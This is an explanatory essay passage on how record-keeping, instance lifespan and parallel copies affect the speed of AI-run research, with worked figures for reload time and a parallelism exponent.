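Better records reduce reload time. In the earlier model of reload time, suppose each instance can work for 80 hours, including an hour for writing up, and reload time grows in proportion to the progress made so far. To finish a 2,000-hour project, the records must be good enough that each hour of earlier progress adds less than about 2.4 minutes of reload time. For Newman's 200,000-hour project, the limit is 1.4 seconds.

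No one could learn what happened in an hour of work from a summary read in 1.4 seconds, so each new instance would need records that allow it to safely ignore almost everything. That is possible if the project consists of nearly separate parts. If it doesn't, longer-lived instances would help, but less than one might expect. An instance that could work for 2,000 hours would still have only 36 seconds to catch up on each hour of earlier progress.

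These figures are in human working time. An AI can read far more text in 1.4 seconds' worth of human work than a person could, so the limits are looser for anything it can learn by reading, but not for what it can learn only by rerunning a slow experiment.

Developers can improve records without waiting for a new kind of model, as they did in Anthropic's Fermat project.

### Many short-lived copies or a few long-lived ones

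If records are good enough, a company can run very many short-lived copies of an AI. How much this speeds up research depends on how well the copies can work in parallel. Economists often assume that the output of N researchers working at once grows as N^λ, where λ is less than 1 because people duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. If λ is one half, 100 copies make progress only ten times as fast as one. Epoch AI has used the same kind of model to study AI research.

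Making each worker faster avoids this penalty. Lifland and Jurkovic's superhuman coder involves 30 times as many agents as a company has engineers, each working 30 times as fast. If λ is one half, the extra agents speed up the work by a factor of about 5.5, and their extra speed contributes the full factor of 30.

Suppose a company can afford either 1,000 short-lived instances or 100 long-lived ones, because the larger contexts cost ten times as much. To be worth the money, each long-lived instance would have to be ten times as productive if λ were 1, but only about 3.2 times as productive if λ were one half. If the instances differed only in how long they spent catching up, and λ were one half, the long-lived ones would be the better choice once eight-hour instances each spent more than about five and a half hours catching up.

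The choice between many copies and a few experienced instances therefore depends on the work. Many copies suit a search like the one for the Navier–Stokes proof, but a laboratory that can test only forty cells at a time would gain more from a few instances that had learned enough to choose those cells well.

Companies currently run mostly short-lived AI instances and keep human researchers on their projects. OpenAI's researchers often have several agent sessions going at once, and Udinmwen reports that some spend up to $23,000 a day on them. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so somebody on the project may still remember what an agent forgets when its session ends.
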